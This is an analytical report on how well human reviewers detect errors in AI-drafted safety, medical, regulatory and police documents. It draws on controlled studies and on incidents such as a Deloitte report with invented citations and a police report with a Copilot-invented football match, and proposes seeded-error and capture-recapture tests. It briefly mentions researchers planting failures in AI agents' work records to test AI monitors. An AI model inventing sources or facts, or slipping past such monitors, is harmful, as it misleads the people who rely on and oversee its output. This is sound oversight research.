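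The difficulty of checking best explains the differences in detection rates. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. Across the experiments, detection rates tended to be higher where a reader could more easily confirm an error.

| Test | What the reviewer could compare the text with | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
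| AI-drafted replies to patients | No source document | 25–35% |
| AI-written medical summaries (Bedi and colleagues) | The source record | 50% of omissions |
| Radiology reports (Shen and colleagues) | Other parts of the same report | 65% |
| Radiology reports (Zhou and colleagues), radiologists only | Other parts of the same report | 78–80% |
| Radiology reports (Gertz and colleagues) | Other parts of the same report | 80–89% |

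The pattern is only suggestive because the studies also differ in who wrote the text. The first two tests used AI drafts and the last three used human reports, so AI authorship could also explain the pattern in the table. The variation within Shen's and Zhou's studies is more convincing because people wrote all the reports. In both, readers found left–right and other location errors more often than omissions.

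### Where review worked well

Reviewers can be very good at correcting machine-written text. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words, which often make nonsense of the sentence. But when a language model invents a test interval or leaves out an allergy, the text still reads well. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify in AI-generated notes.

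The best of Shen's radiologists, a senior reader, found 60 of the 64 errors and raised false alarms on only 2% of the reports. Two of the residents found fewer than half as many errors. A company that assigns whichever reviewer is free that week could therefore lose more in error detection than it would gain from any change in the software.

Researchers have also tried to make reviewers more selective in what they trust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. Each rating was an average of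 ratings from three language models of different families.

The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the size of the loss in the 2025 trial, though the model and the physicians were different. It is also a better result than most experiments with confidence scores have had, probably because the rating didn't come only from the model that gave the advice and so worked more like a second opinion. The physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The rating would also fail when the three models make the same mistake as the drafting model, and showing a green light for a wrong answer could be worse than showing no rating.

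### Safety engineers and quality staff

None of these experiments tested safety engineers or quality staff, and none used a hazard analysis, a safety case or a batch record. None asked people to find flaws in someone else's safety argument, so they provide no human baseline for that task. The closest participants were the NASA researchers and engineers who tried the detailed source display, but that study didn't count corrected errors. Any detection rate for a safety review is therefore an estimate based on other professions.

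The estimate fits drug-safety narratives best, because reviewing one is very close to what Bedi's clinicians did. The main difference is that a company can give its reviewers an explicit list of what a narrative must contain, which should help them catch errors.

A master production record is more like a radiology report, because its entries are short and specific and many mistakes would contradict another entry or a specification. An experienced quality reviewer might catch wrong weights and mixing times about as often as radiologists catch their colleagues' errors. The comparison doesn't hold for a missing requirement, such as process validation at Purolea, because nothing else in the documents would have contradicted the draft.

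Accident analyses are the least like anything in these tests. The engineers who review them have some advantages, such as having days to work and being able to redo a calculation. But a licence chapter can run to 208 pages, while most of the volunteers read texts that took them a few minutes. Reviewers in the tests who were told to look for errors could also assume there were some to find, while an engineer who has approved 30 good sections in a row has less reason to expect an error in the next.

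Zhou's results apply most clearly to the choice of who signs off on a document. The non-physicians, who were reading outside their field, found a fifth of the omissions and raised the most false alarms. A site manager who approves a specialist's accident analysis, or a general quality officer who approves a toxicology summary, is in much the same position. Such a person can check that the sections agree with each other, but shouldn't be the only one looking for omissions.

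A company that hasn't tested its own reviewers would be prudent to assume that one careful reading of an AI draft against its sources finds about half of the errors. In a draft with ten errors, five would remain. A second reviewer who also finds half would leave two or three if their misses were unrelated, and nearly four if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. Either number is too many for a tier 3 document, so its second engineer shouldn't just read the draft again.

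## What review found and missed in real documents

Controlled tests use short texts with known errors, whereas real drafts are longer and contain an unknown number of errors. The evidence on real drafts comes from trials in which experts examined an AI draft, and from documents whose errors were found after approval.

### A reactor safety analysis at Idaho National Laboratory

The trial that produced the doubled leak limit also included a review by nuclear safety analysts. Sinha Roy and colleagues had Microsoft's drafting tool write the first chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case. The chapter described a generic gas-cooled reactor, which existed only on paper, in a real test facility.

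The analysts' most serious comments were about features in the draft that belong to other reactors. The facility can host reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat, but the draft gave a figure of 600. One analyst suspected that the model had generalised from larger reactors of the same type. The draft also described emergency core cooling and a system that controls the reactor with boric acid, although this design relies on neither. A passage on hydrogen production had no obvious purpose.

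The draft contained few numbers and no tables, and it didn't make clear which systems belonged to which safety class. The model caused only some of these problems. Engineers hadn't yet settled some of the values the analysts expected, so no source document contained them, and the people who wrote the prompts hadn't asked the analysts what each section should cover.

Many other comments were about wordiness, repetition and numbering. Some sections described what they should contain without providing it. These faults are easy to notice, but correcting them leaves reviewers less time to check facts such as the reactor's power.

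The analysts estimated that the draft could save about half the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Nobody timed a person finishing the chapter or writing one from scratch, although Sinha Roy and colleagues call the saving "demonstrated" elsewhere in their report. The analysts may be right, but an estimate made after reading a draft doesn't account for errors the reader didn't notice. The chapter was also mostly description, and using AI to draft an accident analysis might save less time.

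In a separate comparison, the team gave the Microsoft tool and two chatbots the same prompt for one section of the chapter and scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Quality | Microsoft tool (gpt-4o) | ChatGPT (gpt-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |
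| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The model behind the Microsoft tool was almost two years old, so its score is a poor guide to how newer models would perform in the same software. The averages also give every quality equal weight. ChatGPT never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, but still scored 3 ("adequate") for completeness.

Even the text that received the perfect score contains a possible inconsistency. Sinha Roy and colleagues praise Claude's description of the protection system for its detail. In the passage they quote, the system uses two-out-of-four voting, so any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown, but only three independent channels are described, in separate racks. Both statements could be true if a fourth channel is somewhere else, but a reviewer should have asked about the mismatch, and they don't comment on it.

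The team also changed the tool's retrieval settings one at a time. They varied passage length, relevance, how much text neighbouring passages share, how many neighbours the tool adds to each match, and how many passages it may take from one document.

| Setting (baseline) | Changed to | Effect on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text (180 tokens) | 0 | Covered the first buildings well but didn't reliably reach the cooling systems |
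| Shared text (180 tokens) | 360 | Repeated its introduction near the end |
| Neighbouring passages (1) | 2 | Read smoothly but left dimensions "to be confirmed" |
| Passages per document (4) | 1 | Read like a generic template |
| Passages per document (4) | 6 | Included first-person advice about what to write first |
| Passages per document (4) | 8 | Described more subsystems but contained "[Facility Name]" |

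For most settings, the team compared only one draft per setting, and the tool's drafts vary even when nothing changes, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The table is more useful as a list of problems reviewers can expect. A reviewer would easily notice the placeholder "[Facility Name]", but could miss that a draft omits the cooling systems without an outline to check against.

### The Department of Energy's licensing trial

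The 208-page licence chapter started from better material, since specialists had written the source documents. Everstar, a nuclear software company, used its tool Gordian to turn these existing safety documents into a chapter in the format the NRC expects. According to Nuclear News, experts had also written the instructions that controlled each step of the drafting, including a rule that the tool must cite its sources. The reactor was again a generic gas-cooled design.

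One expert then checked the chapter for accuracy, gaps, consistency and language. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) praised the chapter's "quality, rigor, and depth" and the tool's ability to identify missing information. A department spokesperson gave Nuclear News a more modest description from the same review, saying the chapter was what one would expect of a "Revision 0" document, a first issue that engineers will later revise.

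The spokesperson also said that the tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. The department had left this out of its announcement. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 600 and 700 °C and must never exceed 850 °C. If the draft gives 850 °C as the top of the normal range, an operator could run the reactor right up to its safety limit. Searching the source for 850 wouldn't reveal the error, because the number does appear there, so the reviewer has to check what it refers to.

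The chapter was incomplete because it was based on incomplete preliminary documents. The spokesperson called this "not a failure of the tool", which is a reasonable judgement of the software. But the reviewer still has to find what is missing, and Gordian's list of gaps helps only if somebody has tested how many gaps it misses.

The department compares the one day the tool took to generate the text with the four to six weeks a team usually needs. It doesn't report how long the experts spent on the instructions or how long the review took, and it gives no count of errors. It plans a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies and a scoring scheme for the drafts, which would both make a later trial more informative.

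### AI-drafted summaries for drug trials

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends FDA an investigational new drug application, which includes summaries of the laboratory and animal studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) had an AI tool called AutoIND draft these summaries for two applications from the drug company Takeda. FDA had already cleared both applications with human-written summaries.

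| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Source reports | 61 (18,870 pages) | 58 (11,425 pages) |
| AI drafting time, measured | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Manual drafting time, estimated | About 100 hours | About 100 hours |
| Overall quality score | 69.6% | 77.9% |

The 97% saving compares a measured time with an estimate from experienced writers. It covers only the first draft, and Eser and colleagues didn't time the corrections. If a writer needed another 30 hours to finish the first application's summaries, the saving would fall to about 66%.

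Such a draft is hard to review because the source file is too long to read in full. A hundred hours for 18,870 pages is 19 seconds a page, so the human writers probably didn't read everything either, but they presumably knew which parts of a toxicology report to turn to. A reviewer who gets the AI's text without having done the writers' work has to decide where to look.

One experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts on seven qualities. Correctness was above 89% in every part of both applications. The toxicology summaries scored much lower on completeness, at 32% and 59%, and on emphasis, at 7% and 37%, because they described methods at length and covered the most important results only briefly. The drafts were three to five times as long as summaries written by experts, which could easily lead a reviewer to think nothing was missing.

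The percentages are averages of ratings from 0 to 3, so 89% for correctness doesn't mean that 89% of the statements were true. Eser and colleagues infer from the overall scores that 10–25% of the content needed revision, but that doesn't follow, and it fits poorly with their finding that 70–80% of cases needed cutting.

Their claim to have found no critical regulatory errors is harder to accept. They had defined a critical error in advance as one likely to change how a regulator interprets the drug's safety, effectiveness or compliance. Their two examples were a wrong "no observed adverse effect level" (the highest dose at which a study finds no harm) and the omission of the required dose-formulation analysis (the laboratory check that the animals received the intended dose).

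The expert review found both kinds. The AI had assigned no-adverse-effect levels to test-tube studies, where the measure doesn't apply, and left out the dose-formulation analysis every time it was required. It also reported a link between dose and effect where none existed, confused an increase with a decrease, and gave a wrong time for the start of an effect. The experts thought no single error would necessarily have prevented the company's approval. Eser and colleagues don't explain why errors that match their own examples weren't critical. Perhaps the experts judged each case too minor to count.

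Weave, which makes AutoIND, and Takeda jointly funded the study, and several of the researchers own shares in one of the two companies. The researchers acknowledge relying on a single assessor. They had the original summaries but didn't have them scored on the same scale, so readers can't tell how far 70% is from what people achieve.

The evidence on hazard analyses is more limited. Wu and colleagues tested models on car-industry cases and scored their answers against engineers' answers. The experiment measured the models' errors, but not how many of them an engineer would have corrected when reviewing a draft that contained them.

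### Deloitte's assurance report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules for penalising people who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. The department needed Deloitte's report as independent evidence that the system worked as intended. Safety documents serve a similar purpose, though this report isn't one.

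The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant for two jobs that looked clerical: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. Deloitte described this in a letter of 2 September 2025 that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released.

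The final report, dated 4 July 2025, credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote and cited a journal article that doesn't exist. It also misspelled a judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

At least two groups had looked at the document before then. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but not all. On 1 July an official at the employment department emailed Deloitte 12 comments on formatting, nine about broken links and three about page numbers (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The emails don't show whether the invented works were already in that draft. If they were, testing the links would not have exposed them, because those citations had no links.

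An outside academic, Chris Rudge, found the errors, and the Australian Financial Review reported them in late August, according to Fortune (2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of them from the newspaper's questions. In letters released by the department (2025), a senior official complained that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without telling the department that AI had caused them. She asked Deloitte to return the last payment of A$97,587.

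Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. In September it wrote that the review had taken place but had missed some errors. In October its chief executive apologised in a letter because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if somebody read the output but skipped the checks that the firm required. Deloitte did not identify the reviewer in either letter or say what they checked the citations against. It could reconstruct which tools it had used and for what, so it could account for the drafting better than for the review.

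Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a full review, and the firm delivered a corrected version on 26 September. The new version disclosed the use of AI. In its list of changes, Deloitte said this disclosure covered the code analysis that the department had approved, but didn't mention disclosing the assistants that had worked on the citations.

The released papers include a spreadsheet, apparently the department's, that records a check of each reference. This directed search found sections of an Act that don't exist, a Senate report credited to the wrong committee, and two authors with their first names swapped. The report also cited an Ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017 when it was number 2. The checker flagged this error in footnotes 52 and 79 but marked the same citation "Accurate" in footnote 85.

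Replacing an invented source with a real one also creates a risk that the new source may not be relevant. The spreadsheet lists Deloitte's suggested replacement for the non-existent article, which was supposedly about behaviour and the social security system. The suggestion is a real article by the same author, but it is about how the Australian Information Commissioner's office is organised. Karp reported in the Australian Financial Review that two academics questioned whether the corrected report's citations of their work were relevant. On its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations notes that it replaced the report again in February 2026 "to address identified corrections".

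Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors didn't affect its findings. That may be right, because the findings rested largely on code, documents and interviews. But if a firm can replace a citation without affecting the argument, the citation wasn't supporting it. In a safety analysis, a citation that doesn't support the argument would be a fault even if the source were real.

The word "assurance" may have led readers to expect more checking than they got. Deloitte described its work as advisory and not done to Australian auditing standards in the limitations section of *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

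### West Midlands Police and the invented match

The second case is closer to a safety document. In England, a safety advisory group brings together a council, the emergency services and others to advise on safety at public events. On 16 October 2025, the group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa football club not to give any tickets for a match on 6 November to fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. After public criticism, the group's chair asked West Midlands Police for a written report on the intelligence behind its risk assessment, so the group could reconsider the question on 24 October.

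The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham in November 2023, but the two teams hadn't played each other then. The head of the police inspectorate set out preliminary findings on the case in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). One police interviewee told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination".

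The group decided on the ban before it received the report, so the invented match can't have caused the original decision. It could still have affected the reconsideration, for which the chair had asked for "robust" information.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report. The table gives five of them.

| Police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match; an interviewee traced it to Copilot |
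| 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed for an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam | 1,200, according to the Dutch police; about 2,000 in the force's own records |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Somebody threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer had hearing loss |

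Cooke links only the invented match to AI. The figure of 5,000 officers may have come from a misunderstanding, because the Dutch police recalled telling the force that France had used that many for a match in Paris. That would be the same kind of mistake as giving one reactor the features of another. Checking only the AI-written sentences would have left the other errors in the report.

The officer in charge of tactics for the match wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it without the checks that would have shown whether the facts were right. The force had an intelligence unit that could have validated the contents, but some of the material never passed through it, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the match took no part in preparing the report.

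Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the police assessment. Most of the errors exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam or the Maccabi fans' part in it. A reviewer who already agrees with a recommendation has little reason to question facts that support it, so a reviewer with no stake in the outcome is a better choice.

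The Sunday Times raised concerns about the report on 23 November after speaking to the Dutch police. The inspectorate then collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, but it couldn't establish what the Dutch police had told the force at a video meeting on 1 October. This was because nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

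The report had no note that the sentence came from Copilot. The chief constable told inspectors that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026. Eight days later he apologised to MPs for giving them wrong evidence, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). A note would have let him answer correctly and given whoever approved the report a reason to check the sentence.

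In September 2026 the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put strong quality checks on intelligence products that involve AI. It also wanted safety advisory group members to declare any use of AI and have a person verify all AI-generated material, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The former chief constable and three others were then under investigation for gross misconduct, and the force had already banned AI from similar intelligence work. A ban would prevent another invented match of this kind, but the seven other inaccuracies could still have got through.

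### Comparing the trials with the incidents

The experts in the trials found some difficult errors. A reviewer has to know a reactor's design to recognise that it doesn't use boric acid, and know the rules to notice that a summary lacks a dose-formulation analysis. The errors missed in Australia and Birmingham were much easier to check. Searching a library catalogue would have shown that the books didn't exist, and checking a list of past fixtures would have shown that the match never took place.

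This doesn't fit the controlled tests, where reviewers tended to find more errors when the text was easier to check. That is probably because the volunteers had to read each text, whereas nobody seems to have looked up the invented books or the match before the documents went out. Both errors were also in material that looked like background. A reviewer who saves effort for the main findings will skip the footnotes and the history, where a model can invent facts as easily as anywhere else.

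Timing may also have mattered, because Deloitte used AI on the citations after the substantive work was finished. If a company lets staff use AI to format a document after the technical review, the reviewer's signature covers a text the reviewer never saw. A word-for-word comparison of the reviewed and formatted texts would show any changes.

Neither kind of evidence gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the documents contained. Suppose the Idaho analysts had listed 20 errors in their chapter. That list would be 80% of the errors if the chapter contained 25, but only 25% if it contained 80. Incidents are even less informative, because newspapers don't report the documents that reviewers corrected properly.

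Like the controlled tests, the trials probably make review look better than it usually is, because the experts' task was to find faults and they knew a machine had written the text. The organisations that ran the trials also had an interest in good results, although they published many of the faults.

The incidents are also a skewed sample because outsiders exposed the errors by checking public facts, such as details of a book or a football match. Outsiders have no such access to the leak limit of a private containment building or a mixing time in a drug factory's master record. FDA learned that Purolea hadn't reviewed its AI-written procedures only because inspectors visited the plant. The lack of similar scandals over nuclear or pharmaceutical documents is therefore weak evidence that their reviewers catch more errors.

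## Measuring whether a review process works

A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by deliberately planting errors, called seeded errors, in a draft. It knows how many it planted, so it can calculate the share reviewers found, which it can't do with real documents like Deloitte's report.

Tests that plant errors to see whether human reviewers catch them seem to be rare. The safety lab Apollo Research has planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) found no published test of this kind on the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

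### What approvals, edits and reading time show

If reviewers approve 98% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewers may be approving drafts without checking them properly. A lower rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors, since they may be sending drafts back over headings. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a recorded review can be weak evidence that an organisation was able to detect a problem. Training records have the same weakness. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklist items, such as whether overseers know that people tend to overtrust AI, with tests of whether those overseers notice wrong outputs.

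Reviewers don't always correct the errors they notice, so edit rates can understate how many they detect. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts changed 21% of the wrong ratings and 17% of the correct ones, so the number of edits was a very poor measure of the number of errors. When asked whether they agreed with the AI, however, they objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and only 10% of the correct ones.

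Time on page shows only how long a page was open. A very short time is good evidence of a poor review, but a long time is only weak evidence that the review was good. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that forcing people to search for longer in difficult visual searches did not reduce the number of targets they missed. Showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at didn't help either, as the title of *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* indicates.

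Time is also a misleading measure when a company compares two ways of working. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got it right. Lijo recommends that auditors check the final documents from both ways of working without knowing which one produced each document.

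### How to run a seeded test

1. Choose errors that match the real ones in type and severity. The best source is a log of errors that reviewers have corrected in AI drafts, together with those that people found after release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording the severity of each defect and how long it took to surface. If a quarter of the serious errors in the log are omissions, a quarter of the serious seeds should be too.

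2. Plant the errors in copies, a few to each. For their test of AI reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues used copies with four errors each as well as clean copies, which show how often a reviewer raises false alarms. They also checked whether a blatant error distracts from a subtle one. The AI reviewers found between 45% and 50% of the errors however severe the others in the copy were, but people may be easier to distract.

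3. Seal the list. Before the review starts, someone who isn't involved in it records where each seed is, what the text said before, what it says now and how serious the error would be. Sending a hash of the list to an outsider makes later changes detectable.

4. Put the copies through the ordinary review, with the usual reviewers, software and deadline. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when.

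5. Remove the seeds before release. The safest way is to discard the test copy and transfer the reviewers' genuine corrections to the clean original. Someone then checks every entry on the sealed list against the final text.

6. Score the result by type and severity. Lijo counts an error as caught only if the reviewer corrects it to the true value. For a document, a clear query that would lead someone to the right value could also count, provided the company decides this in advance.

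### From seeds to escaped errors

If reviewers find 26 of 40 seeded errors, the detection rate is 65%, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. Seeding 160 errors would roughly halve its width.

If the reviewers also find 13 real errors, and they find real errors at the same rate as seeded ones, the drafts contained about 13/0.65 = 20 real errors, so about 7 escaped. At the two ends of the interval, the total would be about 17 or 26, so between 4 and 13 escaped. The true range is wider, because luck also affects how many real errors the reviewers find.

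The overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 10 of the 40 seeds were omissions and the reviewers found only 3 of them.

| Type of error | Seeds found | Detection rate | Real errors found | Estimated total | Estimated escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| All others | 23 of 30 | 77% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 26 of 40 | 65% | 13 | 23 | 10 |

This calculation gives 10 escaped errors instead of 7, most of them omissions. The 30% estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 11% to 60%, so a company that cares about omissions needs to plant more than ten of them.

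The intervals also assume that each seed is independent evidence. Forty seeds that one engineer reviewed in one afternoon are weak evidence about that engineer's colleagues, because individual detection rates can differ widely, as they did among Shen's radiologists. A test should therefore spread its seeds over several reviewers and documents.

### Estimating from two reviewers

A company can also estimate escaped errors without planting any. Two reviewers check the same draft separately and then compare their lists. Suppose A finds 12 errors, B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. B found 8 of A's 12, or two-thirds. If B found two-thirds of all the errors, then B's 10 are two-thirds of 15:

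12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so the estimate is that one error remains.

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. Eick and others adapted it to software inspection by treating each inspector's list as a catch, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. If the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. That happened in a document review described in *Context Engineering* (2026). Chapman's version avoids the problem:

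(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (8 + 1) − 1 = 14.9

The estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same hard errors. Suppose the draft also omits six hazards that neither A nor B would think of. The counts of 12, 10 and 8 and the estimate of 15 stay the same, but the true total is 21, so seven errors have escaped instead of one. The seven omissions that every AI system missed in Litvak's test were errors of this kind.

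The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on numbers and B on hazards, they might have only 2 errors in common, and the formula would give 60. The estimate also rises if they describe the same fault in different words and someone counts it as two. A second reviewer from another field helps find errors but makes this estimate less reliable.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the counts that the method needs: errors found only by A, only by B, and by both. Here they are 4, 2 and 8. B must not see A's comments before reviewing, since copied findings increase the overlap and lower the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate, so a result from two is only a rough warning and not a reason to stop checking.

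Planted errors can show how far off the formula is. Suppose the company plants 40 errors. Reviewer A finds 20 of them, and reviewer B finds 18, including 15 that A also found. The formula estimates only 24 planted errors, so its estimate of real errors from the same two reviewers is probably too low as well.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial X-ray images of baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

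Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 specialists. Cancer was still present in only about 1% of all cases, and the specialists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the specialists later read all 100 mammograms in a test session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the specialists had missed during normal work.

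The clinic and the test session differed in more than the frequency of cancer. However, radiologists would presumably take more care with patients who seemed real, which makes the result harder to attribute to those other differences.

*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection fell logarithmically as targets became rarer. Players of a security-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the same is true of document review, frequent wrong numbers won't keep a reviewer alert to a much rarer error, such as a missing accident scenario.

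*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more willing to answer "absent" when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not consistently decline. Professionals were affected too. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. One experiment, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no rise in misses when targets were rare, perhaps because its task was easy.

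All of these experiments used pictures, and reading a safety analysis is a different task. Still, they suggest that an engineer who is used to error-free drafts may notice a doubtful setpoint and still let it pass. Raising a query should therefore be easy, and nobody should penalise a reviewer for queries that turn out to be unfounded.

Adding reviewers can reduce the share of errors caught if the company requires a majority to agree that something is an error. Suppose three reviewers each find 40% of the errors independently. A majority will notice only 35% of the errors, although at least one reviewer will notice 78%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with images of blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed just over half of those images, and majority votes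 missed more. An item should therefore stay open if even one reviewer objects.

### Seeds as a remedy

Planting targets can itself improve detection. Wolfe's team tried seven ways to improve detection, including having people work in pairs and slowing them down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

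Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the planted targets through the task instead. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and after each planted target the screen showed them where it was. The students found more real targets, but only of the kinds the researchers had planted. When every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding an O.

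Planted targets may help people find more targets partly by making them more willing to report one. In an experiment by Chen and Howe with more realistic images, planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made cancerous cells more common among the images with known answers.

For document review, this suggests planting every important type of error, including omissions. A company that plants only wrong numbers may train its reviewers to find only wrong numbers. After scoring, it should also tell reviewers which planted errors they missed, but it should avoid confirming that each clean section is clean as they finish it. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every search was associated with a stronger tendency to answer "absent", probably because it kept reminding people that targets were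 rare.

Putting 40 errors in one short draft is useful for finding weaknesses quickly, but it probably overstates the share of errors reviewers catch in everyday work, where errors are less common. Spreading the same 40 errors over several months would give a more realistic detection rate.

### A working precedent at airports

Airports already plant false threats during live work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the system records the result. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

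Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the false threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about 34% looked unrealistic, after the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and some were where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

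Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. It is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on false threats also do better on certification tests. A seeded detection rate for documents has the same limit, but it can still show that one team finds more errors than another, or that a team has got worse over time.

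The airport system has an advantage over document review because its false gun exists only on the screen, whereas a false pressure value stays in the document until someone removes it.

### What can go wrong with seeds

A seeded error left in a live document could cause the accident that the review is meant to prevent. Working in copies greatly reduces this risk, but people can still paste a paragraph from the wrong file. The document shouldn't go out until someone has accounted for every seeded error. After the test, the company should label the test copy so that nobody mistakes a signed page with a false setpoint for the real one. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official reports. The radiologist learned that a case was a test only when trying to file an abnormal report.

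Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed code for computer chips. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers to database questions. The checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of the planted errors, but the full system stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

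Neither result is about people, but human review carries the same danger. If reviewers find 65% of the seeded errors but only 45% of the real ones, then finding 13 real errors implies that about 29 were present and 16 were missed, rather than the 7 that the 65% rate would suggest.

The best protection is to reuse real errors. In two experiments on software requirements, researchers put 15 to 29 errors back into each document, using errors that people had made while writing it or discovered later in development. Errors that surfaced after review are especially valuable, because a collection of errors caught by reviewers leaves out the ones they miss.

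Planting an error can also leave an accidental clue. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the planted errors that copied a figure from another company and so left the same number in the draft twice, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. If someone changes a relief valve's pressure in section 2 but not in section 6, the test measures whether reviewers notice a contradiction. The error has to appear in both sections to test whether they check the source.

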